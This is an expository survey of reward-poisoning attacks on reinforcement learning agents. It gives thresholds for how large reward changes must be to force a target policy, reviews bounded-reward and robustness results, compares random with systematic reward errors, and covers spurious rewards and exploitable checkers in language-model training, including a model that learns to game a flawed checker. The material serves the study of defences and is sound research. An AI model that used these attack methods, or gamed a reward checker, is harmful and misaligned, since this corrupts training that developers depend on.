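Xu's bound on Q-values covers a reward function that someone alters once and then leaves alone. An attacker might hope to do better by reading the agent's table at every step and adjusting each change to suit. Zhang and colleagues show that this freedom doesn't push the estimates any further. If every change is smaller than Δ, then after enough training every entry in the agent's table satisfies

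Q*(s, a) − Δ/(1 − γ) ≤ Q(s, a) ≤ Q*(s, a) + Δ/(1 − γ)

where Q* is the correct value.

The proof compares the agent with two imaginary agents that start with the same table and make the same sequence of moves. One always receives Δ more than the true reward, and the other Δ less. In the Q-learning formula, a higher reward or a higher estimate for the next state never lowers the new estimate, so the real agent's estimates stay between those of the imaginary agents. Since the imaginary agents receive rewards that follow a fixed rule, standard results guarantee that their estimates converge. As in Xu's bound, a change of Δ at every step adds up to Δ/(1 − γ), so their estimates converge to the correct values plus or minus that amount.

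The theorem applies to an agent that stores its value estimates in a table, keeps trying every action in every state, and lowers its learning rate at a suitable pace. It gives no figure for how long training must last, and the agent may follow a bad policy for a long time before the bound applies. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that estimate values with a neural network.

### Three thresholds

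An attacker who adds Δ to every reward in a task that never ends raises all the Q-values equally, so the agent's choices stay the same. To change which action looks best, the attacker has to push the values of two actions in opposite directions. In the worst case, the best action loses Δ/(1 − γ) and its rival gains as much. The ranking survives if the action gap is larger than the two shifts combined:

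action gap > 2Δ/(1 − γ)

Solving for Δ, and using the state where the gap is smallest, gives the safety threshold for the whole task:

Δ1 = (1 − γ) × smallest action gap / 2

If every change is smaller than Δ1, the agent eventually learns the correct policy in every state.

An attacker with a target policy in mind may face a higher barrier, because the target has to hold in every state the attacker cares about. The hardest of these states is the one where the attacker's preferred action is furthest behind the best one:

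Δ2 = (1 − γ) × largest gap the target policy must reverse / 2

If the reward change is smaller than Δ2, the attacker can't make the agent keep the target policy. The agent may still fail to settle on the correct policy, because the change could be large enough to overcome smaller gaps elsewhere.

The last threshold is a guarantee for the attacker:

Δ3 = (1 + γ) × largest gap the target policy must reverse / 2

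If the cap is above Δ3, an attacker can enforce the target policy on all but a finite number of steps, even with a non-adaptive attack.

The factor of 1 + γ comes from the link between rewards and Q-values. As *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (2022), a conference tutorial, explains, every table of optimal Q-values corresponds to exactly one reward function:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × the expected best Q-value in the next state

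Moving two Q-values toward each other by slightly more than half the gap between them is enough to reverse the gap. Changing Q-values by at most x changes the rewards by at most x + γx, because each reward depends on the current Q-value and the discounted Q-value one step later. When x is half the gap, this bound equals Δ3.

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) had already derived a bound of the same form for rewards in a stored dataset. Its bound on the largest single change doesn't depend on the number of records, but its bound on the sum of the changes grows in proportion to it.

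Between Δ2 and Δ3, these theorems don't say whether an attack can succeed.

### The thresholds in the corridor

In the corridor of five squares, the target policy has to reverse only the gap at the wall, which is also the smallest, at 0.1385 before rounding. The thresholds are:

Δ1 = Δ2 = 0.1 × 0.1385 / 2 = 0.0069

Δ3 = 1.9 × 0.1385 / 2 = 0.132

The unpoisoned rewards span a range of 1. The agent is certain to recover if no reward changes by more than 0.7% of that range, and the attack is certain to succeed if the attacker can change rewards by more than about 13% of it.

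A more damaging target would be harder to enforce. If the attacker also wanted the agent to turn back from the fourth square, one step from the goal, the attacker would have to reverse a gap of 0.361. This would raise Δ2 to 0.018 and Δ3 to 0.343. Δ1 would stay at 0.0069 because it is the limit below which the attacker cannot cause any lasting mistake, and the wall would still be the easiest place to cause one.

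Zhang and colleagues tested attacks on the corridor with caps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, running each attack 1,000 times for 100,000 steps. With a cap of 0.2, which is above Δ3, the non-adaptive attack from their proof worked as expected. The agent's estimates failed to match the target on an average of about 9,430 of the 100,000 steps. Attacks also succeeded with a cap of 0.1, which is below Δ3, but adaptive attacks lost their usual speed advantage at that cap.

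Each move carries a penalty of 0.1, so an attacker limited to changes of 0.1 can remove the penalty for walking into the wall. Changes of a tenth of the reward's range were enough to alter the learned behaviour, even with this simple, hand-designed reward.

The result suggests that Δ3 is higher than it needs to be. Zhang and colleagues also point to an earlier method by Huang and Zhu that finds non-adaptive attacks with smaller changes than Δ3 requires. But the agents in the experiments used a fixed learning rate of 0.9, while the theorems assume one that shrinks, and a run of 100,000 steps can't show that a policy will last forever. The smallest cap was about 14 times Δ1, so the experiments don't show how close to the safety threshold an attack can succeed.

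Δ1 is cautious for this task because it is calculated as if the attacker's changes added up forever, to 10Δ. The agent needs only four moves to walk from the wall to the goal. Over four moves, the attacker can lower the discounted total by at most Δ + 0.9Δ + 0.81Δ + 0.729Δ, or about 3.4Δ. Bumping into the wall first adds a fifth move, so the attacker can raise the total for that alternative by at most about 4.1Δ. The agent therefore still ranks the two options correctly as long as 7.5Δ is less than 0.1385, which allows changes of up to 0.018. This limit is well over twice the published threshold but less than a fifth of the penalty for one move.

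### Larger rewards and larger gaps

Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best actions are far better than the alternatives. Multiplying all the rewards by the same number enlarges every gap but achieves little. If each move in the corridor cost 1 and the goal were worth 10, every Q-value and every gap would be ten times larger. Δ1 would rise to 0.069 and Δ3 to 1.32, but both would be the same share of the reward range as before.

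Multiplying the rewards by a constant helps only against an attacker whose maximum change doesn't grow with the rewards. It won't help against someone who flips a "good" rating to a "bad" one, because the flip always covers the whole range. For the same reason, perturbation sizes from two papers can be compared only after dividing each by that paper's reward range.

A designer can do better by changing the balance between rewards. Suppose each move in the corridor costs c and the goal is still worth 1. The gap at the wall is then

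0.073 + 0.656c

With no penalty for moving, the gap is 0.073. A penalty of 0.1 gives the published value of 0.139, and a penalty of 0.2 gives 0.204. The best policy and the range of the rewards are the same in all three cases, but Δ1 rises from 0.0036 to 0.0102. Rewarding the agent only for reaching the goal would give roughly half the safety margin of the published version. Extra reward terms meant to speed up learning can also widen or narrow gaps.

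The discount factor γ has a less obvious effect. The table shows the formulas' results for the original corridor, with a step cost of 0.1 and three values of γ.

| Discount factor | Gap at the wall | Δ1 | Δ3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.017 | 0.052 |
| 0.9 | 0.139 | 0.0069 | 0.132 |
| 0.99 | 0.106 | 0.0005 | 0.105 |

As γ approaches 1, the agent gives more weight to distant rewards, and small changes can add up over more steps. Between the first row and the last, the safety threshold falls by a factor of more than 30, while the change that guarantees the attacker success doubles. A far-sighted agent therefore has a much weaker safety guarantee, but it isn't necessarily easier to attack. The main effect is a wider range of changes for which the theorems guarantee neither safety nor a successful attack. Designers have little freedom to lower γ, because it determines how far ahead the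 agent plans.

### Rewards with a fixed range

The attacker in the corridor can produce rewards that the environment never gives, such as the −0.2 that results from subtracting 0.1 from the reward for an ordinary move. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) examine attacks in which every altered reward must stay between 0 and 1, as the original rewards do.

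Rangi and colleagues measure attack cost as the sum of all the reward changes over T episodes of training, and look for attacks whose cost grows more slowly than T. If an attack works, the agent takes the target actions almost all the time. An attacker who has to adjust the rewards for those actions, even slightly, must do so in nearly every episode, and the total grows in proportion to T. Rangi and colleagues therefore require the attacker to change only the rewards for other actions.

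Under these rules, some target policies are impossible to enforce. One example amounts to two rooms, A and B, and an agent that makes two moves per episode. On each move, the agent can stay or switch rooms. Staying earns 0.25 in room A and 0.6 in room B, while switching earns 1 from either room. The attacker wants the agent to always stay.

An agent that starts in room A earns a total of 0.5 by staying there for both moves. If it switches to room B and then stays, it earns 1 for switching and 0.6 for staying. The attacker can cut the reward for switching to 0, but no lower. Switching first is still the better plan, by 0.6 to 0.5, even if the attacker knows everything about the environment.

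If negative rewards were possible, the attacker could set the reward for switching to −0.2, and the alternative would earn only 0.4. Rangi and colleagues prove that when rewards are unbounded, an attacker can enforce any target policy without knowing the environment in advance, and the total change to the rewards grows roughly with the square root of T. Training for a hundred times as many episodes would then raise the total only about tenfold. Individual changes can still be large, because the attack relies on heavy penalties for the few occasions when the agent departs from the target. A cap on the size of each change could therefore stop an attack even if its total change is small.

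According to *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making*, an attacker can make the agent learn any target policy if the reward changes are unlimited and can depend on the agent's action. If the changes can depend only on the state, some policies are unreachable. For example, when two actions always lead to the same next state, the attacker can't make one more attractive than the other.

Even with rewards limited to a fixed range, an attacker could still change the two-room agent's behaviour by raising the reward for staying in room A from 0.25 to slightly more than 0.3, which would make two stays worth more than 0.6. This breaks the rule about target actions, and the attacker would have to keep doing it throughout training. That may be feasible if the training run is short or the attacker has plenty of access. Rangi and colleagues also show that an attacker who can replace the agent's actions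 as well as its rewards can enforce any target policy within the range, again with total manipulation that grows roughly with the square root of T.

Developers can clip any reward to a chosen range, so this protection is available for learned rewards as well as hand-designed ones.

### Targets that stay expensive

The two-room example shows that an attack can be impossible with only small reward changes. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues provide a test for whether a particular task is safe, which applies to linear Markov decision processes. In these tasks, a list of numbers, or *features*, describes each combination of state and action. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the chances of reaching each next state depend on them in a similar way. Changing one weight therefore changes the rewards for many combinations. An ordinary table is the special case in which each combination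 has its own feature.

The test takes a target policy and searches for weights that would make it look best. It finds the largest margin, ε*, by which the target action can beat every alternative in every state the target policy visits. The weights must stay within a size limit and leave the rewards for target actions unchanged. This makes the search a convex program, which standard software can solve efficiently.

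If ε* is positive, the target is attackable. The proof assumes a *no-regret* learner, whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero. Such a learner tries inferior actions in a shrinking share of episodes. The attacker only has to change a reward when the agent departs from the target, so the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the length of training.

If ε* is zero or negative, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call the task *intrinsically robust* against that target. No reward function of the permitted kind makes the target strictly best without changing the target's own rewards. The attacker has to keep interfering throughout training, and the total interference grows at least in proportion to the length of training. In the two-room example, ε* is 0.5 minus 0.6, or −0.1.

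The features an agent uses to estimate reward can protect it from poisoning. Suppose an agent has to choose a low, medium or high setting, and it assumes that the reward follows a straight line from low to high. Its estimate for medium is then always the average of the other two, so medium can never come out strictly best. An attacker who wants the agent to choose medium therefore has to keep altering the rewards. An agent that estimates each setting separately doesn't have this protection. However, the straight-line assumption also prevents the agent from learning to prefer medium when medium really is the best choice.

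Here, "robust" rules out only attacks whose total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the length of training, so an attacker who can change the rewards more may still succeed. An attack must also work against every no-regret learner for a task to count as "attackable", so a task counts as robust if even one such learner resists. The proof uses LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm, with a modified setting that makes its estimates increasingly conservative as training goes on. Attacking a different learner on the same task might require less change to the rewards.

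The result is consistent with the thresholds for the corridor. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that with a cap of Δ on each change instead of the limit on the weights, the margin is positive whenever Δ exceeds Δ3.

### The test on control tasks

Few realistic tasks are linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained neural networks to find features that made four standard benchmarks approximately linear. They chose a target behaviour for each: a simulated running robot (Half-Cheetah) would run backwards, a car in a valley (Mountain Car) would climb the wrong hill, a pendulum would stay horizontal instead of upright, and an agent crossing a frozen lake would miss its goal.

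The features differed each time the team trained the networks, and so did the test's result on the same benchmark. For each benchmark, the team collected 100 versions that tested as attackable and 100 that tested as robust, then attacked them all for up to 20,000 episodes.

| Benchmark | Called attackable: agent learned the target behaviour | Called robust: agent did not learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
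| Mountain Car | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |
| FrozenLake | 98% | 93% |

The team also checked whether the attacker changed the rewards less as training went on. This happened in every version that the test classified as attackable, while 92–100% of those classified as robust showed no such slowdown. The check is crude because it compares later changes with a straight line fitted to the first 500 time steps.

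These predictions are accurate, considering that the benchmarks don't strictly meet the theory's assumptions. But the agent learned the target behaviour in 7–12% of the versions that the test classified as robust, so a developer couldn't treat that classification as a guarantee. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say that a classification based on the learned features may not hold for the original environment. The equal numbers of attackable and robust versions also don't show how common robust tasks are, because the team repeated the training until it had enough of each, sometimes stopping it early and tuning the settings by hand.

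Verdicts are also unreliable when ε* is close to zero. In a separate trial on artificial tasks, the team added random noise to the reward weights. When ε* was clearly positive or negative, at least 98% of the verdicts stayed the same at every noise level. When it was within 0.1 of zero, only 60% stayed the same at the highest noise level. Noise in the features was more disruptive, and even small amounts could flip many verdicts.

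The most informative result for hand-designed rewards is that some versions of the same benchmark were classified as attackable and others as robust, even though their reward code was the same. People wrote that code in all four cases, and the versions differed in their learned representation. In the corridor, two hand-written rewards with the same range and the same best policy had safety margins that differed by a factor of almost three. How easily a changed reward misleads an agent therefore depends on the action gaps, the discount factor and the agent's representation of the task, and a designer who writes the reward by hand still has to check all three.

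## Random reward errors compared with deliberately chosen ones

The thresholds for the corridor are worst-case limits, based on the assumption that an attacker picks every change. Most wrong rewards are accidental, caused by problems such as faulty sensors or buggy tests, and agents often learn well despite them. Researchers have even trained successful agents on random or reversed rewards.

Training can succeed despite random reward errors because the errors can cancel out over many attempts, a cautious algorithm can keep an agent close to behaviour that was already good, and a pretrained language model may already have the ability that the reward is supposed to teach. With one partial exception in offline learning, none of this stops an attacker who chooses which rewards to change, so success under random errors is not evidence that poisoning is hard.

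### Errors that average out

Suppose a coin toss decides whether each reward in the corridor goes up or down by 0.4. These changes are about three times the 0.132 threshold above which an attacker is certain to succeed, but their average is zero. After 100 tries at the same move, the average error in its reward is typically about 0.04, and after 10,000 tries about 0.004. A Q-learning agent that lowers its learning rate at a suitable pace therefore still learns the correct values. If every change went in the same direction, the average error would stay at 0.4 however long training lasted.

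Averaging works less well with a fixed learning rate. At a rate of 0.5, the latest reward always makes up half of the new estimate, so the noise never disappears. In the corridor, this noise alone would keep an estimate fluctuating by about 0.23, more than the smallest action gap.

Some errors are harmless even though their average isn't zero, such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number or, in a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward. The corridor task ends at the goal, so adding a constant can change the best policy. If someone adds 0.3 to every reward, an ordinary move earns 0.2, and wandering forever is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9), or 2. Reaching the goal earns only 1.2 and stops the rewards, so the best policy is now to avoid the goal.

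An error that depends on the state or action can do the same with a smaller change. Adding 0.15 only to the reward for bumping into the wall makes endless bumping worth 0.5, compared with 0.39 for walking to the goal.

### Correcting for noise

*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) presents a correction for random errors that don't average to zero. Suppose the true reward is either 1 or 0, and a faulty sensor reports 30% of the 1s as 0 and 10% of the 0s as 1. The correction replaces each reported 1 with 1.5 and each reported 0 with −0.17. When the true reward is 1, the agent receives an average of 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17, or about 1. When the true reward is 0, the average is about 0.

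The corrected rewards vary more, so the agent needs more experience. The theoretical bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s)², where s is the sum of the two error rates. Here s is 0.4, so the factor is about 2.8. If the error rates add up to 1, the reported reward doesn't depend on the true one, and no correction is possible.

The team tested the method on CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 for every step, up to 200. The noise turned some of these rewards into −1. If 70% of them change, a step earns −0.4 on average, so the agent does best by dropping the pole quickly. A Q-learning agent scored 170 at a noise rate of 0.1 and 57 at 0.7. With the correction, it scored 178 at the higher rate.

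Designers rarely know the error rates, so Wang and colleagues also estimated them during training. On five Atari games with a noise rate of 0.3, this version raised scores by an average of 81%, although the score in Seaquest fell from 409 to 262.

In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025) dropped the requirement that rewards take only a few possible values. They divided the reward range into intervals and trained a model to predict a reward's interval from the situation and the action. The agent then learned from the model's corrected rewards. They tested the method on four simulated robots, randomly moving some rewards into other intervals at several noise levels. It achieved the best score or came within 5% of it in 44 of 48 settings, compared with about a quarter of the settings for the best earlier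 method.

Both teams assume that an error depends only on the true reward, not on where the agent is or what it does. Their methods estimate the true reward from the value that appears most often in a given situation. If an attacker falsifies the reward for one particular move every time, the false value is the most common one, so the methods do not correct it.

### Goal rewards with the sign flipped

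Majadas and colleagues studied an attacker who, with a fixed probability, reversed the sign of the agent's reward each time it reached a goal. They used 50 random grids of 20 by 20 squares, with goals worth 0.25, 0.5 or 1. In the main experiments, the agents learned for 1,000 episodes before the attack began.

If the attacker flips the sign of 30% of the goal rewards, each goal is worth 40% of its true value on average. Everything else still earns 0, so on average the attack multiplies every reward by the same positive number, which should leave the best policy unchanged. In practice, all the agents that explored at a fixed rate got worse. Some later recovered partially, but when the attacker flipped more than 40% of the goal rewards, the agents lost their policies completely.

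The fixed learning rate of 0.125 helps explain the difference. If an agent's estimate for entering the best goal has settled at the average of 0.4, three flipped rewards in a row lower it to about −0.06. The goal then looks worse than wandering, which earns 0, so the agent stops going there and no longer collects the unflipped rewards that would correct the estimate. Majadas and colleagues also identify consecutive flips as the most damaging.

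Agents did better when they started by moving at random and gradually explored less over 5,000 episodes. When the attacker flipped fewer than 30% of the rewards, these agents needed only a few extra steps to reach a goal. When the attacker flipped 50%, the average reward for reaching a goal was zero, and the agents never learned the way to one.

Scattered flips were also inefficient. At a flip rate of 30%, the attacker needed more than 1,000 flips to destroy some of the policies. At 70%, fewer than 400 were enough, and an attacker who flipped every goal reward needed about half as many. Each flip was a large change, since turning a reward of 1 into −1 changes it by twice the range of honest rewards.

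### Caution in offline learning

An offline agent learns from a fixed log of past behaviour and can't try actions itself. Offline algorithms are therefore often *pessimistic*, meaning they treat actions missing from the log as if they would turn out badly.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used five algorithms to train about 16,000 offline agents on simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward without falling. For many of the agents, the team replaced every reward in the log with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. These agents often did better than the behaviour in the log, and sometimes better than agents trained on the true rewards.

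One example is a small grid world where the agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings ended as soon as the agent touched lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic learner expects the worst wherever the recordings end, so it heads for the key, where they continue. It learned the same policy from all three wrong rewards.

The hopping robot's logs have a similar bias. A recording ends when the robot falls, so the longest ones tend to show good hopping. Before training on wrong rewards, the team also deleted the moves that ended a run, so the logs contain no falls.

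The tolerance disappeared when the logs lacked this bias. Every recording of the simulated running robot lasts 1,000 steps, however well it runs, and agents trained with wrong rewards on these logs mostly did no better than the logged behaviour. Training on logs that mixed several policies also required good rewards. Even on favourable logs, results varied by algorithm, and one popular algorithm failed almost completely with wrong rewards on a walking robot.

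Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent approximately maximises whatever reward it receives, as long as it can stay within the behaviour covered by the log. If everything it could keep doing within the log is nearly optimal, no set of rewards within a fixed range can do much harm, even if an attacker chooses them. This protection is lost if the log contains bad behaviour that the agent could keep up. Collecting more varied data can improve the best policy available but also make the agent more dependent on correct rewards.

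Even if a robot learns only behavior recorded in its log, an attacker who changes the rewards can still influence which behavior it learns. If a delivery robot's log contains two safe routes, the rewards determine which one it learns. The experiments don't test this, because they used three crude reward replacements and didn't search for the most harmful rewards. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who can forge the recorded movements as well as the rewards, since false records could make a dangerous route look like one the robot has already taken.

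### Random rewards for language models

Developers often train language models on *verifiable rewards*, where a program checks each answer and gives it a 1 or a 0. In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the model answers each question several times. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for those answers, then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely.

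In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded answers by coin toss instead of checking whether they were correct. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Random rewards raised its accuracy by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1 points.

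Random rewards helped Llama and OLMo models little or made them worse. On AIME 2025, which was held after all the models' training data had been collected, correct rewards clearly helped the Qwen model more than the other rewards did, which changed its accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

A coin toss carries no information about which answers are right, so the model must have had much of the ability already. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It got 61% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the rest. After training on random rewards, it used code in up to 95.6% of its answers. Making it begin its answers with code, without any training, raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points.

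Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat simple prompting before researchers credit it with improving a model's reasoning. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues conclude that large gains on Qwen models do not necessarily mean the models became more capable.

Researchers disagree about how random rewards bring out this ability. Shao and colleagues attribute it to *clipping*, a limit on how far one update can change the probability of each word or part of a word. The limit allows larger increases for habits that are already common. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the same Qwen model often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. They calculate that clipping has too small an effect to guide learning, and suggest that strong models benefit because they give fewer wrong answers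 that could be rewarded by chance.

Another explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, both rates were zero. *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, a 2026 paper, similarly proposes that spurious rewards switch Qwen models from reasoning to retrieving memorized answers.

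When Wu and colleagues trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and reversed rewards, given for wrong answers instead of right ones, quickly damaged the model's mathematical ability. Consistently wrong rewards could therefore harm a model that had seemed unaffected by the rewards it received.

Memorised tests can't account for every gain, though. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic arithmetic problems and two versions of OLMo-2, saved just before and just after the start of a training stage with more task-focused data. In each comparison, both versions learned from the same answers and the same random rewards. With answers written by the earlier version, that version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. With the later version's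 answers, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7.

The later version's results varied widely. Its best run, which used answers from the weaker version, rose from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain in that condition was only 4.5 points. Mao and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the starting model and the behavior the prompt elicits from it. This helps explain why a model can improve without useful feedback, but it is little help in predicting what would happen if an attacker consistently rewarded one kind of answer.

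### Noisy checks and exploitable ones

Programmed checks also make mistakes, which give a more realistic test than coin tosses. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such errors. If the errors are random, the main quantity is

J = 1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of right answers rejected

J also determines how many extra samples the correction by Wang, Liu and Li needs. When J is positive, right answers still receive more reward on average than wrong ones, but the difference is smaller. At zero the reward carries no information, and below zero it favours wrong answers.

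*Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested this by flipping unit test results while training a small Qwen model to write Python. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model solved 20.8% of problems on the first try after training with correct results. With J at 0.3, it solved 16.0% when most errors were good code marked as failing, and 14.6% when most were bad code marked as passing. The model learned nothing when J was zero and collapsed when J was negative.

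Other models tolerated more errors. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 76% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, when J was still 0.4. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that noise mainly affects the speed of learning if the reward remains informative, but that the pattern of errors also matters. Flipping up to 15% of rewards in whole groups of answers lowered scores by less than two points, while flipping 10% individually lowered them by three to five.

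Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used models from the Qwen family, and many tested them on benchmarks they may have memorised.

Corrections designed for random errors can fail when the errors follow a pattern. In one study in the review, researchers used a model's own wrong answers as the reference answers. One such correction failed even when the researchers gave it the true error rates.

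Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors on the same kind of arithmetic task. Random errors mostly delayed learning. For the systematic errors, they made the checker accept any answer with a particular feature that the model could easily produce. The model learned to produce the feature instead of solving the problems, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the feature earned the false reward only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

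## Published reward-poisoning attacks on standard agents

An attacker can deliberately give reward errors a pattern. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) point out in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* that the mathematics is the same as for a teacher who picks rewards to guide a pupil. Most early attacks were designed for an attacker who knew almost everything about the agent's task. Later ones need much less knowledge, but many of them change rewards so much that a simple check could catch them.

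### Bandits and stored data

The simplest agents to attack solve *bandit* problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options. There is only one state, so no choice affects what comes next. Websites use bandit algorithms to decide which articles or advertisements to show. Zhang and colleagues list several papers from 2018 and 2019 in which altered rewards caused standard bandit algorithms to pick an inferior option.

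Suppose readers rate one article 0.6 on average and another 0.4. There are no future rewards to consider, so γ is 0, and Δ1 and Δ3 both equal half the gap, or 0.1. The attack fails below that limit and can succeed above it, with no uncertain range.

An attacker who stays close to the limit has to lower every rating of the better article and raise every rating of the other. An attacker who only lowers ratings for the better article needs changes of more than 0.2, but the algorithm soon shows that article only rarely, so there are few ratings to change. The attack that makes larger individual changes therefore changes the ratings less in total.

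*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* extended this work to agents that learn from a stored log in tasks with many states. The learner averages the recorded rewards for each action in each state, estimates where each action leads, and calculates the best policy from these estimates. The attacker can read the whole log and knows how the learner uses it. They can change any reward by any amount, but can't change the recorded states and actions.

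The attacker looks for the smallest overall change to the rewards that makes the target policy better than every alternative by a chosen margin. This optimization problem is convex, and it has a solution for any target policy if every action appears at least once in every state.

The paper's first example has two states. Staying in a state earns 1, moving to the other earns 0, and the attacker wants the agent to keep moving. With a required margin of 1, the attacker's best solution is to swap the two rewards, which changes each of the four records by 1, the full range of the honest rewards. Without the margin, changes of just over 0.5 would be enough.

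In the second example, the attacker wants an agent to take a different route through a grid where the original rewards range from −10 to 2. The attack changes 16 rewards, 15 of them by less than 0.6. The largest change is 2.14, or 18% of the original range.

The log in each example holds one record of each move. A real log may hold thousands of records per move, and because the learner averages them, the attacker would have to alter all of them slightly or a few of them heavily. The attacker also needs to know how the learner makes its estimates, which a company has little reason to publish.

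### Unknown learners and environments

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues removed the need to know the learning algorithm. Their attacker knows the environment and assumes only that the agent is a competent learner, such as a no-regret one. The attacker designs false rewards that make the target policy the best one, so any competent agent learns it, and better learners do so more reliably.

The attacker can also change where actions lead. In stock control, for example, supply and demand determine what happens after each order, so an attacker who can influence the market may find this easier than altering rewards. An earlier version of the work, *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), treated the two kinds of change separately. The later version found that an attacker who combines them can make smaller changes overall.

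Rakhsha and colleagues conclude that an attacker can easily teach any target policy under mild conditions. One of those conditions is that the attacker can set rewards freely. When rewards must stay within a fixed range, the attacker can't enforce some targets without extensive changes to the rewards, as the two-room example showed.

*Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also removed the attacker's need to know the environment. It gives the example of a seller who posts fake purchases and reviews without knowing how the platform ranks products. In the paper's set-up, many agents learn the same task one after another, as personal assistants might. The attacker gives the first few agents random rewards, which keep them exploring, and learns about the environment by watching them. The attacker then designs false rewards for all later agents.

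The study measures the attack by a per-step average that includes the size of the reward changes and a fixed penalty for every step on which an agent departs from the target. The exploration stage contributes less to this average as more agents share it. According to the theory, going from 100 agents to 10,000 would cut this contribution about 50-fold. The rest of the average can come close to that of an attacker who knew the environment from the start.

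The proof requires every policy to visit every state, which doesn't happen in many tasks. If each attempt in the corridor started at the wall, an agent that kept bumping into it would never see the other squares. The attacker could also have to sacrifice a very large number of agents. One term in the bound grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies that term by more than 10,000. The sacrificed agents learn from random rewards, and the manufacturer would probably investigate if its first products had learned nothing useful.

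Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues later proved a conditional result for a black-box attacker who faces only one agent and keeps every reward between 0 and 1. The total change to the rewards grows with the number of episodes to the power of 3/4, so training for 100 times as many episodes raises it about 32-fold. The same increase in training raises it tenfold for Rangi and colleagues' attack with unbounded rewards.

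The new guarantee holds for one family of learning algorithms, and only if the attacker's early data pass a series of checks. If the data fail the checks, a different attack might still work on the task.

### Attacks that adapt to the agent

Zhang and colleagues instead gave their attacker more knowledge, including the agent's table of estimates at every step. In the corridor, the non-adaptive attack from their proof missed the target on about 9,430 of 100,000 steps, while a hand-built adaptive attack missed it on about 30.

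The difference between adaptive and non-adaptive attackers comes from how the agent explores. A non-adaptive attacker has to wait for the agent to reach the relevant states on its own, which could take a long time because the agents in these experiments made a random move only 10% of the time. An adaptive attacker can use temporary rewards to lead the agent to a chosen state, then withdraw them once the agent has learned the target action there.

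However, the two figures come from attacks with different caps on how much they could change each reward. The cap was 0.2 for the non-adaptive attack, a fifth of the range of the honest rewards, and 1 for the adaptive attack, the entire range. The higher cap explains only part of the gap, because the best non-adaptive attacks improved only slightly as the cap rose to 1. But adaptive attacks needed a high cap to be fast, so they lost their advantage at a cap of 0.1.

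Zhang and colleagues also varied the length of the corridor from 3 squares to 12, with a cap of 2. The time needed by the best non-adaptive attack they found grew exponentially with length, while the time needed by adaptive attacks grew in proportion to it. Their theory supports this pattern but doesn't fully prove it, because the exponential figure is only an upper limit on how long the non-adaptive attack can take.

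The guarantee for the adaptive attack also weakens quickly as the attacker tries to control more states. Each additional target state multiplies part of the bound by the number of actions divided by the exploration rate. In the corridor, that factor is 2/0.1, or 20, so this part is 400 times larger for three target squares than for one.

To look for better attacks, the team trained a second reinforcement learning agent to choose the false rewards. When this agent started from scratch, it did not achieve all the target actions in any of four experiments. When it started from the hand-built attack, it sometimes did much better. In a 10 by 10 grid, it cut the time needed for one target policy from about 1,000 steps to about 500. In the original corridor with a cap of 1, the improved attack missed the target on only 13 steps.

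*Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) also assumes a well-informed attacker, one that knows the environment and the learning algorithm. The target is an agent that controls a wireless network with panels that redirect radio signals. When the agent is doing well, the attacker reverses or shrinks the reward so that good actions look harmful.

### Deep agents that learn by acting

Most modern agents use neural networks instead of tables. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) argues that an attacker could plausibly know everything about a small table-based task but is unlikely to know everything about a large one. It introduces an attack on deep agents that doesn't require knowledge of the environment.

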